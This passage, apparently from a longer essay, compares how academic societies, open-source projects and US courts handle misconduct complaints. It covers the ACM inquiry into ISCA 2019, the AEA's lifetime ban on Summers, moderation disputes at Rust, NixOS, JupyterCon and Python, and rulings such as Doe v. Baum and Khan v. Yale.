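In June 2019 Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide shortly before the conference where his paper was due to appear. He left notes accusing his adviser, Tao Li, of coercing him into submitting faulty data, according to WUFT's *University of Florida Professor Resigns Amid Investigations Into Student’s Suicide* (2021). Rumours spread that someone had interfered with the paper's review.

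#### The first finding

ACM's staff and ethics committees looked into the rumours and found nothing tangible. Separately, the two groups within ACM and IEEE that ran the conference set up a joint committee. Falsafi and Torrellas announced on the groups' behalf, in *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, that the joint committee had found "no evidence of misconduct" in the review.

Readers complained that the conference had investigated itself. Falsafi and Torrellas denied this in *Information about the ISCA'19 investigation*. They explained that two of the four investigators had no role in the conference, none of the four had reviewed the paper, and representatives of ACM and IEEE had been present throughout. But the other two investigators were leading members of the programme committee, which chose the papers. ACM and IEEE policy kept all four names secret, so outsiders could not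 check for other ties.

The investigative committee mainly interviewed other members of the programme committee. Anyone who had leaked a reviewer's name would have had to admit it to senior people in the same field, who had no documents to contradict a denial. It is not surprising that the investigative committee "received no direct reports of any improper behavior" (ACM, *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation*, 2021).

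#### The second finding

In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential details of submissions, reviewers' comments and authors' names. This was the first verifiable evidence that someone had broken the double-blind review. ACM also learned of a witness whom the first committee had not interviewed.

The second inquiry was much bigger, taking more than 800 hours of work. ACM screened the members of a new committee for conflicts of interest and hired a law firm, professional investigators and forensic experts. They contacted about 75 members of the programme committee, interviewed roughly 20 people in depth, translated hundreds of messages and examined several devices. ACM also set up phone and email lines for anonymous tips.

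The investigators invited the people implicated by the evidence to explain it or supply evidence in their favour. In October 2020, ACM's Publications Board found clear and convincing evidence that several people had shared reviewers' names and scores and colluded to support a paper. It also found that an author had coerced a co-author who kept raising doubts about the results. The committee suspected others of wrongdoing or of not being candid, but did not have enough proof against specific people. Some of them might also have faced a penalty under the lower standard of "more likely than not".

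Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban from publishing and reviewing. Some of those penalised appealed to ACM's president, who upheld every decision. This was a better appeal than the American Geophysical Union offers, because it did not simply go back to the board that had imposed the sanction.

#### Secret names

ACM at first did not name the people it had sanctioned. The elected leaders of its computer architecture group, SIGARCH, asked how anyone could enforce a ban on unidentified people. They also passed on a question from students about how PhD applicants would know that a potential supervisor had been sanctioned. SIGARCH's chair was one of the two people who had announced the first committee's finding.

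Four months later ACM made an exception. In June 2021 its council voted unanimously to revoke Li's membership, and *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, gave the reasons. ACM found that Li had repeatedly given Chen the reviewers' names and scores and asked him to draft supportive comments, which Li then passed to reviewers. Two of them posted the comments. ACM also found that Li had coerced Chen into publishing and tried to thwart the investigation with false theories and spurious procedural arguments. It banned him from its publications until 2036.

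Li's side is hard to find. Times Higher Education's *Florida professor quits after graduate assistant's suicide* (2021) reported that he had earlier written emails accusing Chen's friends of "intensively and maliciously" spreading false information. He did not answer journalists' requests for comment in 2021. The university had forbidden him to communicate with staff or students without permission, and WUFT pointed out that the ban covered the news organisations that followed the case most closely, since students and university staff ran them. A no-contact order protects witnesses, and there was good reason for one here, but it should still leave the respondent a way to reply in public.

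The university found in one inquiry that Li had not engaged in abusive conduct, and in another that he had destroyed documents and improperly used outside communication channels. It put him on paid leave a week after ACM's announcement, and he resigned in April 2021, before it had finished investigating.

The university and ACM examined the same supervisor, but only ACM, which had no power over his job, found that he had coerced his student. They may have asked different questions, because a university's test for abusive conduct need not cover pressure over a single paper. ACM also had unusually good evidence, with messages that survived on devices and records in the conference's software, and it could pay people who knew how to interpret both. A complaint about what a supervisor said in a closed office would not have such records behind it.

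The blogger who reopened the case stayed anonymous. Chen had repeatedly raised his doubts about the paper, but only with the person who had the most reason to ignore them.

### The American Economic Association and Lawrence Summers

In November 2025 a US House committee released thousands of documents from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The documents included messages in which Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary and Harvard president, asked Epstein for advice on pursuing a younger economist he described as a mentee. The Harvard Crimson's *American Economic Association Imposes Lifetime Membership Ban on Summers Over Epstein Revelations* (2025) reported that the exchanges lasted seven months and Epstein called himself Summers's "wing man".

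About three weeks after the release, the American Economic Association (AEA) accepted Summers's resignation and banned him from membership for life. He may no longer attend its events, or edit or referee for its journals. In its statement, the AEA (2025) condemned his conduct "as reflected in publicly reported communications" and declined to discuss its process or reasons further.

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes its complaints procedure as *Procedures Upon Receipt of Complaints Regarding Conduct of AEA Members* (2020, as amended up to January 2025). A case starts with a complaint from a member, which is considered by an ethics committee of the AEA's president and two other board members. Anyone with a personal or professional connection to a party or witness must step aside. If the committee investigates, the respondent should get notice of the complaint, a chance to reply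 and name witnesses, and an opportunity to object in writing to the committee's report. The respondent should also be allowed a supporter, who may be a lawyer. Neither side may cross-examine the other. Sanctions require a two-thirds vote of the board and cannot be appealed.

The AEA said it had acted under its procedures, but did not say whether a member had filed a complaint, who had recused themselves or whether Summers had replied, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these steps took place. The procedures provide for them only "as much as reasonably achievable under the circumstances". They also do not explicitly mention a lifetime ban. The listed penalty is loss of membership for a stated period, after which the person may apply to return, so the board presumably relied on a clause that allows other sanctions.

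The most interesting gap is that the AEA did not publish how many board members recused themselves. Summers was among the best-connected economists in the United States, and the board members who judged him were also leading economists. A strict reading of "personal or professional interest in, connection to, or conflict of interest" could have excluded much of the board. The AEA could have published this number without revealing anything about the woman in the messages.

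The AEA had a decent case for moving quickly. The messages were already public, and Summers had said the month before that he was "ashamed" and that continuing to communicate with Epstein had been "misguided", so an investigator might have added little. But his statement dealt with his contact with Epstein, and the AEA also based its decision on "the trust placed in mentors". Someone should have asked both Summers and the woman whether he had power over her career and whether she objected to his attention, and perhaps the ethics committee did. Summers did not immediately respond to the Crimson's request for comment on the ban.

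Neither the AEA nor the Crimson mentioned a public complaint by the woman. Politicians released messages about her, and newspapers printed them. The strongest argument for the AEA's refusal to say more is that someone in her position can reasonably ask for the details of the case to be kept confidential.

Harvard moved more slowly. Summers went on leave in November, and the university reviewed his ties to Epstein. In February 2026 he said he would resign his professorship at the end of the academic year, according to Axios' *Larry Summers resigns from Harvard professorship amid Epstein probe* (2026), which also reported that a Harvard spokesperson linked the resignation to the review.

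### Dismissal without facts, and facts without dismissal

The American Economic Association's *Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021) explains that the association cannot issue subpoenas, compel third parties to give information or require alleged victims to come forward. It is therefore more likely to investigate a complaint that comes with clear evidence or a finding from elsewhere, or that concerns its own events. Its rules direct members to cooperate, and the committee may count a refusal against them. This gives the association some leverage over respondents who want to remain members, but very little over witnesses who never joined.

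The AEA also pays an outside ombudsperson, who advises members in confidence and can notice when several people report the same economist. But talking to the ombudsperson does not count as notifying the AEA, so the association will do nothing about those reports if none of the people files a formal complaint.

Money can make up for some of this, as it did for ACM. At an illustrative rate of $300 an hour, 800 hours of investigation would cost $240,000. A society with a large membership can occasionally afford that, but a non-profit of eight people can't, so it would be wise to agree in advance who would pay for an outside investigator.

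Universities have better access to evidence. They employ the respondent and often the witnesses, own the email system and can order people to preserve documents. They can also end a career. In November 2026 a federal judge upheld Harvard's power to revoke the tenure of Francesca Gino, a business school professor accused of fabricating data (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino denies the accusation, which dates from 2021. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, so even a university willing to impose that penalty needed about four years.

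In the harassment and coercion cases, the professors resigned before the university process ended. A resignation ends the danger to students on that campus and spares the university a hearing and perhaps a lawsuit, so both sides have a reason to accept it. But Florida's unfinished file on Li is little help to a future employer or student. ACM's ban is easier to find, and anyone considering working with him can read the reasons for it. The ban lasts until 2036, wherever he works.

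## Case reports: open-source projects

ACM needed a long and expensive investigation to find out what a few researchers had written to one another about a paper. Open-source projects often have such evidence from the start, because their contributors argue on public forums and their conferences record talks, but four disputes between 2020 and 2026 still went badly. Moderators at Rust and NixOS resigned because they could not hold their project's leaders to account. Men accused over public statements at JupyterCon and in the Python project complained that the people judging them never properly heard their side.

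### Rust: moderators against the core team

Rust is a programming language developed by volunteers and company employees. Its moderation team resigned in November 2021 in protest at the core team, then the closest thing the project had to a central leadership. In their resignation letter, quoted in Slashdot's *Rust's Moderation Team Resigns to Protest 'Unaccountable' Core Team*, the moderators wrote that the core team had made itself "unaccountable to anyone but themselves", and that this had stopped them from enforcing the code of conduct.

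The leadership gave its account in December, when Levick and Bos (2021), in *Follow-up on the moderation issue*, told about 300 project members that the two teams had disagreed over a case in which the core team "were interested parties". The teams normally reviewed any action against a Rust team member together, but they had no process for such cases. Over eight months of miscommunication, they stopped trusting each other. Bos was writing partly on behalf of the core team, so this is one party's version, but Levick and Bos concede the moderators' main point about the missing process.

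Neither side published what the case was about. Two new moderators closed it in May 2022, more than a year after the dispute began. *Concluding the events of last November* (Sybiern, 2022) described a long-standing problem of communication, interpersonal conflict and burnout rather than a simple breach of the code. Everyone involved remained in good standing. The new moderators acknowledged that the delay, which they blamed partly on poorly defined procedures, had made the process considerably worse for those involved.

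The core team may therefore have done nothing that deserved a sanction. The moderators' complaint would still be valid, because a project needs some way to judge its leaders even when they turn out to be innocent. Leaders are also worse off without one, because they can't get a finding that outsiders will believe.

After the resignation, the team leads, core team, new moderators and the project's representatives on the Rust Foundation's board ran Rust through a shared chat, a stopgap that lasted a year and a half. In the Rust Project's *On the RustConf keynote* (2023), the leaders apologised for inviting a speaker and then downgrading the talk, and mainly blamed the way they made decisions in the chat.

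Meanwhile, the project had interviewed more than 20 of its leaders about what should replace the chat. In *Governance Update*, Levick and Bos (2022) listed failures to avoid, such as leaders holding themselves to different standards or reinterpreting vague rules as they apply them. They wanted important procedures to keep working even if every member of the project were replaced. CFAR had drawn a similar lesson from its own failures. Two of the new moderators joined the seven-person group that drafted the new rules (Rust Project, *Governance Update*, 2022). In June 2023 the Rust Leadership Council (2023), which had one representative from each of the nine top-level teams, replaced both the core team and the chat.

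#### The mutual-removal rule

The Rust Project's council may not overrule the moderators. Under the project's *Moderation, disagreements, and conflicts*, a council member who thinks the moderators ignored their own procedures can start an audit by "contingent moderators". These are at least three people on standby who belong to neither body and whom both have approved in advance. Anyone involved can also demand an audit if the moderators plan a visible sanction against a project member, such as removing them from a role. The auditors check only whether the moderators followed their procedures, so a respondent still has no appeal on the facts.

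If one body believes the other has a systemic problem and they cannot agree on a solution, it can force the other out, but only by removing itself as well:

1. Every member of the body using the rule must agree. The moderators can use it only if they have at least three members, and their representative on the council takes no part in the decision.
2. The council and the moderation team dissolve at the same time.
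3. The top-level teams appoint new council representatives, and the contingent moderators take over moderation until they can find permanent replacements.
4. None of the people removed may serve on either body for at least a year.

If the moderators are investigating a council member whom the rest of the council wants to protect, the council can remove the moderators only by giving up all its own seats, including the respondent's. The moderators cannot use the rule to take over, because they would lose their positions too. If the rule had applied to the core team in 2021, the moderators could have forced the core team out when they left. The drafters hope that nobody will ever use the rule, and that even a hint that someone might will bring both sides back to negotiations.

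The threat is stronger coming from the moderators than from the council. Moderators who are exhausted and about to resign anyway lose little by using the rule. Three people also agree more easily than eight, the number of council votes needed once the moderators' representative steps aside. If each person would independently agree with probability 0.8, three moderators would be unanimous about 51% of the time and eight council members about 17%. The moderators' advantage seems reasonable, since the council has more power in most other respects. But one moderator who is loyal to a council member can block the moderators from using the rule.

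For an ordinary complaint about a council member, the moderators can remove that representative alone, which triggers an audit, and the person's team sends a replacement. This is better than dissolving both bodies, which would do little for a complainant and might force them to start again with people who don't know the case.

A small organisation could copy the standby group more easily than the mutual-removal rule, and it would then know before a crisis who would take over. Rust also publishes the names of its contingent moderators, and none of them may see private information that the moderators received before that contingent moderator was listed. Anyone making a report can therefore check who might read it later.

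### NixOS: moderators against an elected committee

NixOS is an operating system based on Linux. On 27 September 2025, five of its seven moderators resigned over what they called interference by the project's elected steering committee. In the NixOS moderation team's *A statement from members of the moderation team*, they alleged that committee members had:

- stalled some moderation decisions and actively undermined others;
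- pressed for action against particular people and topics, and threatened to interfere further;
- tried to remove moderators without giving a reason;
- tried to install a new moderator to bring "diversity of opinion" and "tension" to the team.

The moderators said they had rejected the last of these people as unsuitable, and that the committee had agreed that at least some of their reasons were disqualifying. Months later, after the candidate petitioned it directly, the committee ordered the appointment anyway. The moderators asked every committee member to resign too.

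One committee member gave a personal reply in the same discussion. He supported the moderators' resignation but refused to resign himself. He said the committee had been trying to make moderation fairer and more objective, and had kept seeing decisions based on opinions and "interpersonal tradeoffs" rather than the code of conduct. He wrote that the moderators answered only to the committee and wouldn't accept even its oversight, so the committee had taken stronger action. He acknowledged the committee should have been more open, but didn't answer the allegation about the appointment. Another member agreed with him and also stayed.

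Both sides say the committee intervened in moderation, and they disagree mainly about whether it was justified. A participant in *A statement from members of the moderation team* thought the committee should have set up rules and then left expert teams to work within them. The committee member replied with a fair objection to the moderators' demand for checks and balances, asking why people elected by the community should answer to people who weren't. Rust's rule partly meets this objection because its moderators can force out the council but can't choose the next one.

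NixOS had nothing similar. The moderators wrote that its constitution offered no "meaningful recourse" against the committee, and another participant in *A statement from members of the moderation team* pointed to Rust's rule as a precedent. Others defended the existing system because the committee was only in its first year and most of its seats were about to come up for election. Voters then elected one of the moderators who had resigned, but the committee member who had replied to the moderators had a year left in his term and kept his seat.

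The long-time participant joepie91 (2025) saw the dispute as a symptom of an older problem. According to *Dazed and confused*, the project's leaders had spent years ignoring complaints about mundane issues such as documentation and slow reviews, and the project had no working method for settling much harder disputes when they arose.

#### Rebuilding the team

In December 2025, the new committee decided to appoint former moderators as an interim team to handle daily work and recruit a permanent team by April 2026. It promised a "firewall" against direct interference by the committee. But the interim team wasn't in place until April, so the committee extended its term to August. One of its five members had resigned in September.

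This timeline comes from Sørensen (2026), in *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process*, whose author sat on the committee and cast the only vote against the plan. She had nevertheless led the committee's work on it, and stepped back in June over a draft of the appeal rules. She wrote that she had once been a target of moderators' hostility herself, with nobody to defend her. By her account, the draft had three faults:

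- **Access.** A banned person could appeal only if two people with permission to change the project's package collection vouched that the ban was a mistake. Current and former holders of that permission needed only one.
- **Evidence.** The committee would keep reports to itself, so the respondent might never see the full case.
- **Delay.** If the committee did nothing for three months, the appeal would fail automatically.

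Sørensen reports that supporters of the draft expected people to protest every ban and wanted to limit the number of appeals. Handling many appeals is a problem for volunteers, but vouching is a poor way to solve it, because a well-connected harasser can find two sponsors more easily than a newcomer who knows nobody.

She also objected that the delay rule penalizes the banned person for the committee's failure to act. She is right, though lifting a ban automatically could be dangerous if the person had threatened someone. Sending an overdue appeal to an outsider, or to a standby group like Rust's, would avoid both problems.

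### JupyterCon: a finding before an interview

Jupyter notebooks are documents that combine code, text and results. In October 2020 Jeremy Howard, who runs the machine-learning site fast.ai, gave a keynote defending them at JupyterCon, an online conference organised by the non-profit NumFOCUS. He was responding to a well-known talk by Joel Grus. Howard reused some of Grus's slides and called him "a brilliant communicator, really funny, and wrong". Two attendees reported Howard's talk as unwelcoming and disrespectful.

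In *I violated a code of conduct*, Howard (2020) writes that NumFOCUS's conduct committee emailed him a week after the talk, promising to tell him what the reports concerned and hear his side. On a call the next day, a representative said the committee had decided to speak first to the people who made the reports. The representative told Howard only that he had made at least two people uncomfortable, and could not say what the reports alleged or when Howard would hear more.

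After another week, the committee invited him to "discuss the results of our investigation", and four people joined the call. They told him he had failed to be kind and had insulted others. When he asked why they hadn't taken a statement from him first, they replied that they had all watched the video. He told them he wasn't emotionally able to discuss it, and ended the call when one of them kept talking about next steps.

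Howard published his account on 28 October, and the committee apologised two days later. NumFOCUS acknowledged that it is stressful to be called to an interview without being told the nature of the complaint. But the committee insisted that it had not yet found a violation and had only used the wrong words. Howard accepted the apology but rejected that explanation, because the committee's email had mentioned results and the people on the call had told him "what we found". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although if the committee hadn't separated gathering evidence from deciding, its members may not have known which stage they had reached.

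The committee handed the case to the NumFOCUS board, excluding any members who had been involved. The board decided that the talk had followed the code of conduct, and NumFOCUS praised it as the kind of exchange that keeps an intellectual community healthy. The appeal to different people therefore worked, but it began only after Howard had gone public. He pointed out that he was financially independent and didn't need NumFOCUS's approval, while other speakers might have felt forced to go along with the process.

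The video showed what Howard had said, but not whether he had insulted anyone. Grus had not complained. According to Howard, nobody at NumFOCUS told Grus about the case, and Grus didn't mind being called wrong. If the committee had spoken to either man first, it might have changed its view before upsetting Howard.

The rules were also confusing, because the conference's code asked people to be "friendly" and "considerate" but linked to a separate NumFOCUS code that listed unacceptable behaviour, including harassment, threats and insults. Howard argued that a code should focus on specific unacceptable acts, because people understand words like "kind" so differently. He had also expected the committee to follow its own manual, which told it to hear the respondent's side before the response team met, but the committee skipped that step.

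### Python: ten reasons and no links

Tim Peters worked on Python from its early years and spent 13 years on the board of the Python Software Foundation (PSF). In summer 2024 he argued at length against a proposal to let the board remove PSF Fellows, an honorary group, without a vote by the wider membership. The change passed with about 81% support.

While members were still debating, the project's elected technical leaders, the Python Steering Council, published *Inclusive communications expectations in Python spaces* (2024), a warning that named nobody. The council criticised people for making light of workplace sexual harassment training, using emojis that others might misread, and resisting moderation. Several readers couldn't tell which messages the council meant. A council member replied there that community members had complained and owed nobody an explanation, and that the council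 had contacted Peters privately beforehand.

On 7 August the council suspended a core developer for three months, on the recommendation of the PSF's conduct working group. It did not name Peters, but he soon said publicly that he was the developer. In *The Shameful Defenestration of Tim*, McDonough quotes the ten published reasons and disputes them one by one. McDonough is a friend of Peters, but readers can use the quotations to judge the announcement separately from his defence.

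One precise reason was that Peters had written 47 of the 177 posts in a discussion. Others were accusations that he had defended "reverse racism" and "reverse sexism", joked about sensitive subjects, used potentially offensive terms and speculated about people's mental health. None included a link or a date. Five of the ten reasons described what his conduct "could" or "may" be taken for, such as harassment or publishing private information, but not whether the working group had concluded that it was.

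Some of the charges should be easy to check. Peters, commenting as tim.one (2025), wrote in *The horse's mouth* that he had never mentioned reverse sexism and had plainly rejected the idea of reverse racism. A link could have settled either point. The charge about harassment training is harder to check. Both sides seem to mean the same story, in which a company sent everyone to training except a senior man accused of harassment, whom it excused. McDonough read the story as criticism of the managers, while the council thought it made light of the subject. Readers can look up the wording but may still disagree about how it would affect someone who has been harassed.

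#### Did he get a warning?

A supporter of the suspension wrote that Peters had ignored several official warnings. McDonough wrote in *Ban Transparency from Tim Peters* that Peters received one message from the council and none from the working group. Peters called the message vague and acknowledged answering it dismissively. He also wrote that the council never put the ten charges to him, and that he agreed within a day to all its conditions for returning, none of which required him to admit a violation.

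Peters added that the council had merely repeated the working group's claims, and that the two bodies said they didn't share evidence or deliberations. If so, the council announced the charges and the penalty without seeing the evidence behind them. The PSF's advisory system had again left it unclear who was responsible, and Peters had nobody obvious to appeal to.

#### The case for secrecy

Supporters of the council made several good arguments in *PR disaster surrounding recent bylaws changes and core developer suspension*. They argued that only the person affected has a right to the details, as few employers publish their disciplinary files. They also said that publishing evidence invites everyone who dislikes the result to demand a retrial, which is miserable for the people involved, and that people may not complain if they expect a crowd to examine their complaint.

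A participant in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension* worried about popular veterans who wear others down in argument and then attack the official channels, which are often the only way to hold them to account. This is a real danger in a community that has honoured someone for decades, and a named critic of Peters would have faced many of his admirers.

Critics replied that secrecy made the leaders appear to be punishing dissent, since Peters had just led the opposition to a proposal that gave the board more power. Vague charges also leave other members unsure what they may say. McDonough noted that the working group and the council had shared members over the years. He asked how many people had complained, whether any of them were outside the two bodies, and whether Peters could publish the emails he had received.

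Answering these questions would not have exposed anyone, unless perhaps there was only one complainant. The council could also have linked to the public posts without revealing who complained, since any of hundreds of readers might have reported them. In an earlier case, the Python Steering Council named the developer it suspended and linked to a previous public warning, but someone still asked for links to the recent threads.

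Providing the links would not have ended the argument, because part of the debate took place on a members-only mailing list and some of the dispute was about tone. But people were still arguing about the case in public the following January, and withholding the links left them with less evidence.

### Moderators who depend on the leaders

Most of what Howard and Peters said is public, so outsiders can check at least part of a decision against it. In the Rust and NixOS disputes, much of the important conduct happened in private messages between leaders and moderators. Projects tend to have better public evidence about ordinary contributors than about how leaders use their power.

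The moderators in both projects depended on the leaders they were supposed to hold to account. Rust's moderators normally shared decisions about team members with the core team, and the NixOS committee claimed the power to appoint and remove moderators. Personal ties add to the problem because volunteers often hold several roles. The woman who chaired Howard's session had helped write NumFOCUS's code of conduct and had co-authored a paper with him, as she disclosed in *The Complexities Of Codes Of Conduct* (reshamas). Nothing suggests that she judged the case, but a committee that excluded people with such ties would have had to pass over someone with useful experience.

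Unlike most researchers, open-source contributors can protect themselves by leaving with a copy of the software. Leaders who drive away enough people may then have to compete with a rival version. Howard did something similar on a small scale when he made his own recording of the talk. But contributors who leave don't get the project's name, its servers or most of its users, so leaving helps a large group that disagrees with the leaders more than it helps one person whom a colleague has mistreated.

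### Why private harassment is different

None of the four disputes is known to have begun with a private report of sexual harassment. Such a complaint may leave no archive, so the respondent's account matters even more than it did at JupyterCon, where the committee could watch a video.

Publishing the evidence would also do much more harm, because the date and place of an assault may identify the complainant to everyone who attended the event, whereas a link to a forum post need not reveal who objected to it. A participant in the Python debate said that if someone were harassing them, they would want a small group with authority to know, rather than a community of thousands.

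Harassment is also harder to get away from than a forum argument, which people can mute. Avoiding a harasser may mean giving up conferences and shared offices that the harasser can keep using.

A project can reasonably use different rules for public and private conduct. It can publish links and the reasons for its decision if all the conduct was public and the complainant agrees or can't be identified from them. If the conduct was private, the project should keep the file confidential but show the respondent enough evidence to answer the complaint, and have someone outside its leadership check the decision.

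## Court rulings on fair procedure and retaliation

People who believe an organisation handled their case unfairly can sometimes ask a judge to review it. The organisation doesn't choose the judge, and each side can challenge the other's evidence, which rarely happened in the case reports above. But the judge usually decides only whether the procedure broke a particular law, not who told the truth about the original incident. Much of that law doesn't apply to charities, software projects or societies.

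### Public and private bodies

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process. Public universities belong to state governments, and since 1975 the Supreme Court has treated a student's place in public education as a form of property. Students at the University of Michigan can therefore challenge an unfair hearing on constitutional grounds, but students at Harvard, a private university, can't. Private institutions have to meet the constitutional standard only if state law or state courts require it, according to *A Return to Normalcy* (2019), a legal bulletin from the State University of New York system.

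Judges decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much the safeguard would burden the institution. A charity could use the same test voluntarily.

Private universities are bound mainly by contract law, so students can sue if a university doesn't follow the procedure it promised them. Some states require slightly more. Bowditch's *Student Discipline on Campus Public vs Private Institutions* (2020) describes a Massachusetts case in which a federal judge thought a private college had probably treated an accused student unfairly by providing no way to test witnesses' credibility in real time. An appeals court reversed the decision, partly because the judge had relied on a case about a public university.

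Charities, open-source projects and professional societies have no constitutional duty to hold a hearing. Members may be able to sue them for breaking their own rules, employees can use employment law, and anyone can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation. A volunteer who has signed nothing may be able to sue only over such a statement. Contract law gives organisations a reason to promise very little, which may be why the American Economic Association offers its safeguards only as far as they are "reasonably achievable".

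### Michigan: a board that heard nobody

In the Sixth Circuit case *Doe v. Baum* (2018), a male student sued the University of Michigan over a finding of sexual misconduct. A female student had reported that she was too drunk to consent when they had sex at a fraternity party. He said that she had agreed and hadn't seemed drunk. The university's investigator spent three months interviewing them and 23 other people. Almost all the men supported his account and all the women supported hers. The investigator found the evidence evenly balanced and recommended closing the case.

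The complainant appealed. A three-member board met twice in private, interviewed nobody, and decided from the investigator's report that she and her witnesses were more credible. Facing possible expulsion, the respondent agreed to leave the university, 13.5 credits short of graduating.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, ruled that a public university must allow cross-examination in front of a neutral decision-maker when it has to choose between conflicting accounts. The judges considered written replies inadequate because they don't allow follow-up questions about a witness's memory or motives, and the decision-maker can't watch the witness answer. The university may stop the respondent from questioning the complainant personally, but it must then let someone else do so on his behalf. This would have added little burden for the University of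 Michigan, because it already allowed cross-examination in every other kind of misconduct case.

The judges' argument about follow-up questions is stronger than the one about watching witnesses, because people are generally poor at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. The court also accepted that a university can do without cross-examination if the respondent admits the misconduct, or if it can prove the case without relying on testimony, for example with a video.

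One of the three judges agreed that Michigan had acted unfairly but thought a panel could put the respondent's questions to the witnesses. He asked who would represent the respondent, who would pay that person, and who would limit their questions.

The court also let the student pursue a claim that the board was biased against men. A federal investigation and years of press criticism had pressed the university to take women's complaints seriously. The board had discounted his witnesses partly because they were his fraternity brothers, but it did not apply the same reasoning to the complainant's sorority sisters. The judges had to assume at this stage that his allegations were true, and they acknowledged that bias might turn out to be the least plausible explanation. An institution's concern for its reputation can work against a respondent, as he alleged, whereas at Berkeley the worry was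 that it had protected one.

### Massachusetts: a panel that asked the questions

In *Haidak v. University of Massachusetts-Amherst* (2019), the First Circuit accepted a hearing in which neither side cross-examined the other. James Haidak and his girlfriend, a fellow student, had fought while studying in Barcelona in April 2013. She reported that he had put his hands around her neck and hurt her. He said that she had struck him and he had only restrained her. The university ordered him not to contact her, but the two continued to call and text each other. On 17 June it suspended him without warning, and he did not get a hearing until 22 November.

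Haidak submitted 36 questions for the complainant. An administrator cut the list to 16, and the hearing board, made up of four students and a member of staff, used none of his exact wording. But it asked her dozens of questions, many covering the same points as his, and alternated between the two of them until it had questioned each three times. The board found him responsible for assault and for breaking the no-contact orders, but not for harassment. The university expelled him.

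The judges upheld the expulsion but ruled that the five-month suspension had violated the student's right to due process. The university waited 13 days before suspending him and offered no evidence that it couldn't have heard him in that time, according to the ruling as quoted by Inside Higher Ed.

Respondents at public universities in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, have no right to cross-examine a complainant, even when the result depends on credibility (Fuller, 2019, *The Cross-Examination of Complainants And the Due Process Rights of Respondents*). But a panel that does the questioning must do so in a way "reasonably calculated to get to the truth" (ruling quoted by SUNY).

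The procedure had other weaknesses. The administrator excluded a photograph of a bite mark that Haidak said the complainant had left on his arm in an earlier fight. When Haidak considered filing his own complaint, an official told him that the university probably wouldn't deal with it until his case was over. At CEA in 2024, the order in which people complained also affected whose conduct the organisation examined.

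The two courts disagree about who should ask the questions, but Michigan's procedure would probably have failed in either, because the people who judged credibility had not heard the parties or witnesses speak. A small organisation could meet this minimum at little cost by having whoever decides the case question both people, at least by video, and put each person's main objections to the other. The Python Software Foundation's working group would not meet it, because it votes before it contacts the respondent.

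The 2020 Title IX rule requires questioning by advisers, so the disagreement mostly affects conduct the rule doesn't cover. This includes anything that happens abroad, such as the fight in Barcelona.

### Yale: weak safeguards and a defamation suit

Cross-examination mainly protects respondents, but a Connecticut Supreme Court ruling gives complainants a reason to care about it too. Yale expelled a student, Saifullah Khan, after a hearing on another student's allegation that he had raped her. A criminal jury had already acquitted him. Khan, who maintains that the sex was consensual, sued Yale and the complainant, claiming that she had defamed him at the hearing.

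Witnesses in court have absolute immunity from defamation suits over their testimony, even if they lied maliciously, though the state can prosecute them for perjury. Some hearings outside court carry the same immunity. In *Khan v. Yale University* (2023), the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled that Yale's hearing did not, because it had too few of the safeguards that discourage or expose lies. Witnesses did not testify under oath, Khan's lawyer could not cross-examine the complainant, Khan had no proper opportunity to call witnesses, and Yale did not provide a transcript.

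The complainant could still claim qualified privilege, a weaker protection that covers honest statements but not malicious ones. An honest complainant should eventually win with this defence. But Khan had alleged malice, and the court found this sufficient at that early stage of the lawsuit, so the complainant had to keep defending herself before anyone had decided whether the allegation was true.

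A university that avoids cross-examination to make reporting less frightening may therefore only postpone it. The respondent's lawyer can question the complainant about the same events in a defamation suit, and the complainant may have to pay for their own defence. This seems unfair to the complainant, who did not design the hearing and may not have known that its rules affected their legal position. The ruling binds only Connecticut courts, but complainants in other states would be wise to ask a lawyer about their state's rules before giving a statement.

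A complaint to a charity or a software project resembles a court case even less than Yale's hearing did, so people who make one should expect qualified privilege at best. So should anyone who passes on a warning. Qualified privilege generally covers a warning given in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it, such as an employer about to hire the person. The sender can lose it by telling people who have no need to know, or by repeating something they know is false. CFAR's dispute council emailed details of a case to a number of people in its community, and would have had a weak defense if the email had defamed anyone.

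A community health team can reduce this risk by recording who made an allegation, any steps taken to check it and how the respondent replied, and by keeping findings separate from reports. The team has more reason to do this in England, where a defendant who relies on truth must prove that the statement was true, than in the United States, where the person suing usually has to prove that it was false.

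### Proving retaliation

The Title IX rule forbids retaliation, but the right to sue over it comes from *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education* (2005), a Supreme Court case brought by the coach of a high-school girls' basketball team. He alleged that the school had punished him for complaining that it treated his team unfairly. Although the Title IX statute does not mention retaliation, the court ruled five to four that punishing someone for complaining about sex discrimination is itself a form of sex discrimination. The majority argued that the law would be hard to enforce if people who complained had no protection, and that teachers and coaches are often in the best position to defend students' rights. A postdoc who sees how the head of a laboratory treats a doctoral student is in a similar position.

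To prove retaliation, a claimant must first show that they did something the law protects, such as making a complaint, and that they were harmed because of it. The employer can then give a legitimate reason for what it did. If it does, the claimant must prove that this reason was false and that they would have kept their job if they had not complained. The Eleventh Circuit's *Joseph v. Board of Regents of the University System of Georgia* (2024) applied this test and shows how difficult the last step can be.

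MaChelle Joseph coached women's basketball at the Georgia Institute of Technology and had complained for years that the men's team got more money and better facilities. On 8 February 2019 she filed a formal complaint of discrimination and retaliation. By then, staff had raised concerns about her, and several players had told the university's lawyer that they were afraid of her. Three days later a player's parent sent a letter accusing her of creating a "toxic" environment. The university hired an investigator, who gave officials a preliminary report before interviewing Joseph. The president's chief of staff texted a colleague, "We will have all we need." After reading an interim report, the chief of staff wrote that it was "not as compelling" as she had hoped.

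The investigator interviewed 40 people, including Joseph. Players described insults, extreme yelling and thrown objects. In a 13-page reply, Joseph denied most or all of the allegations. The university fired her on 26 March, less than seven weeks after her formal complaint and six days after the investigator's final report.

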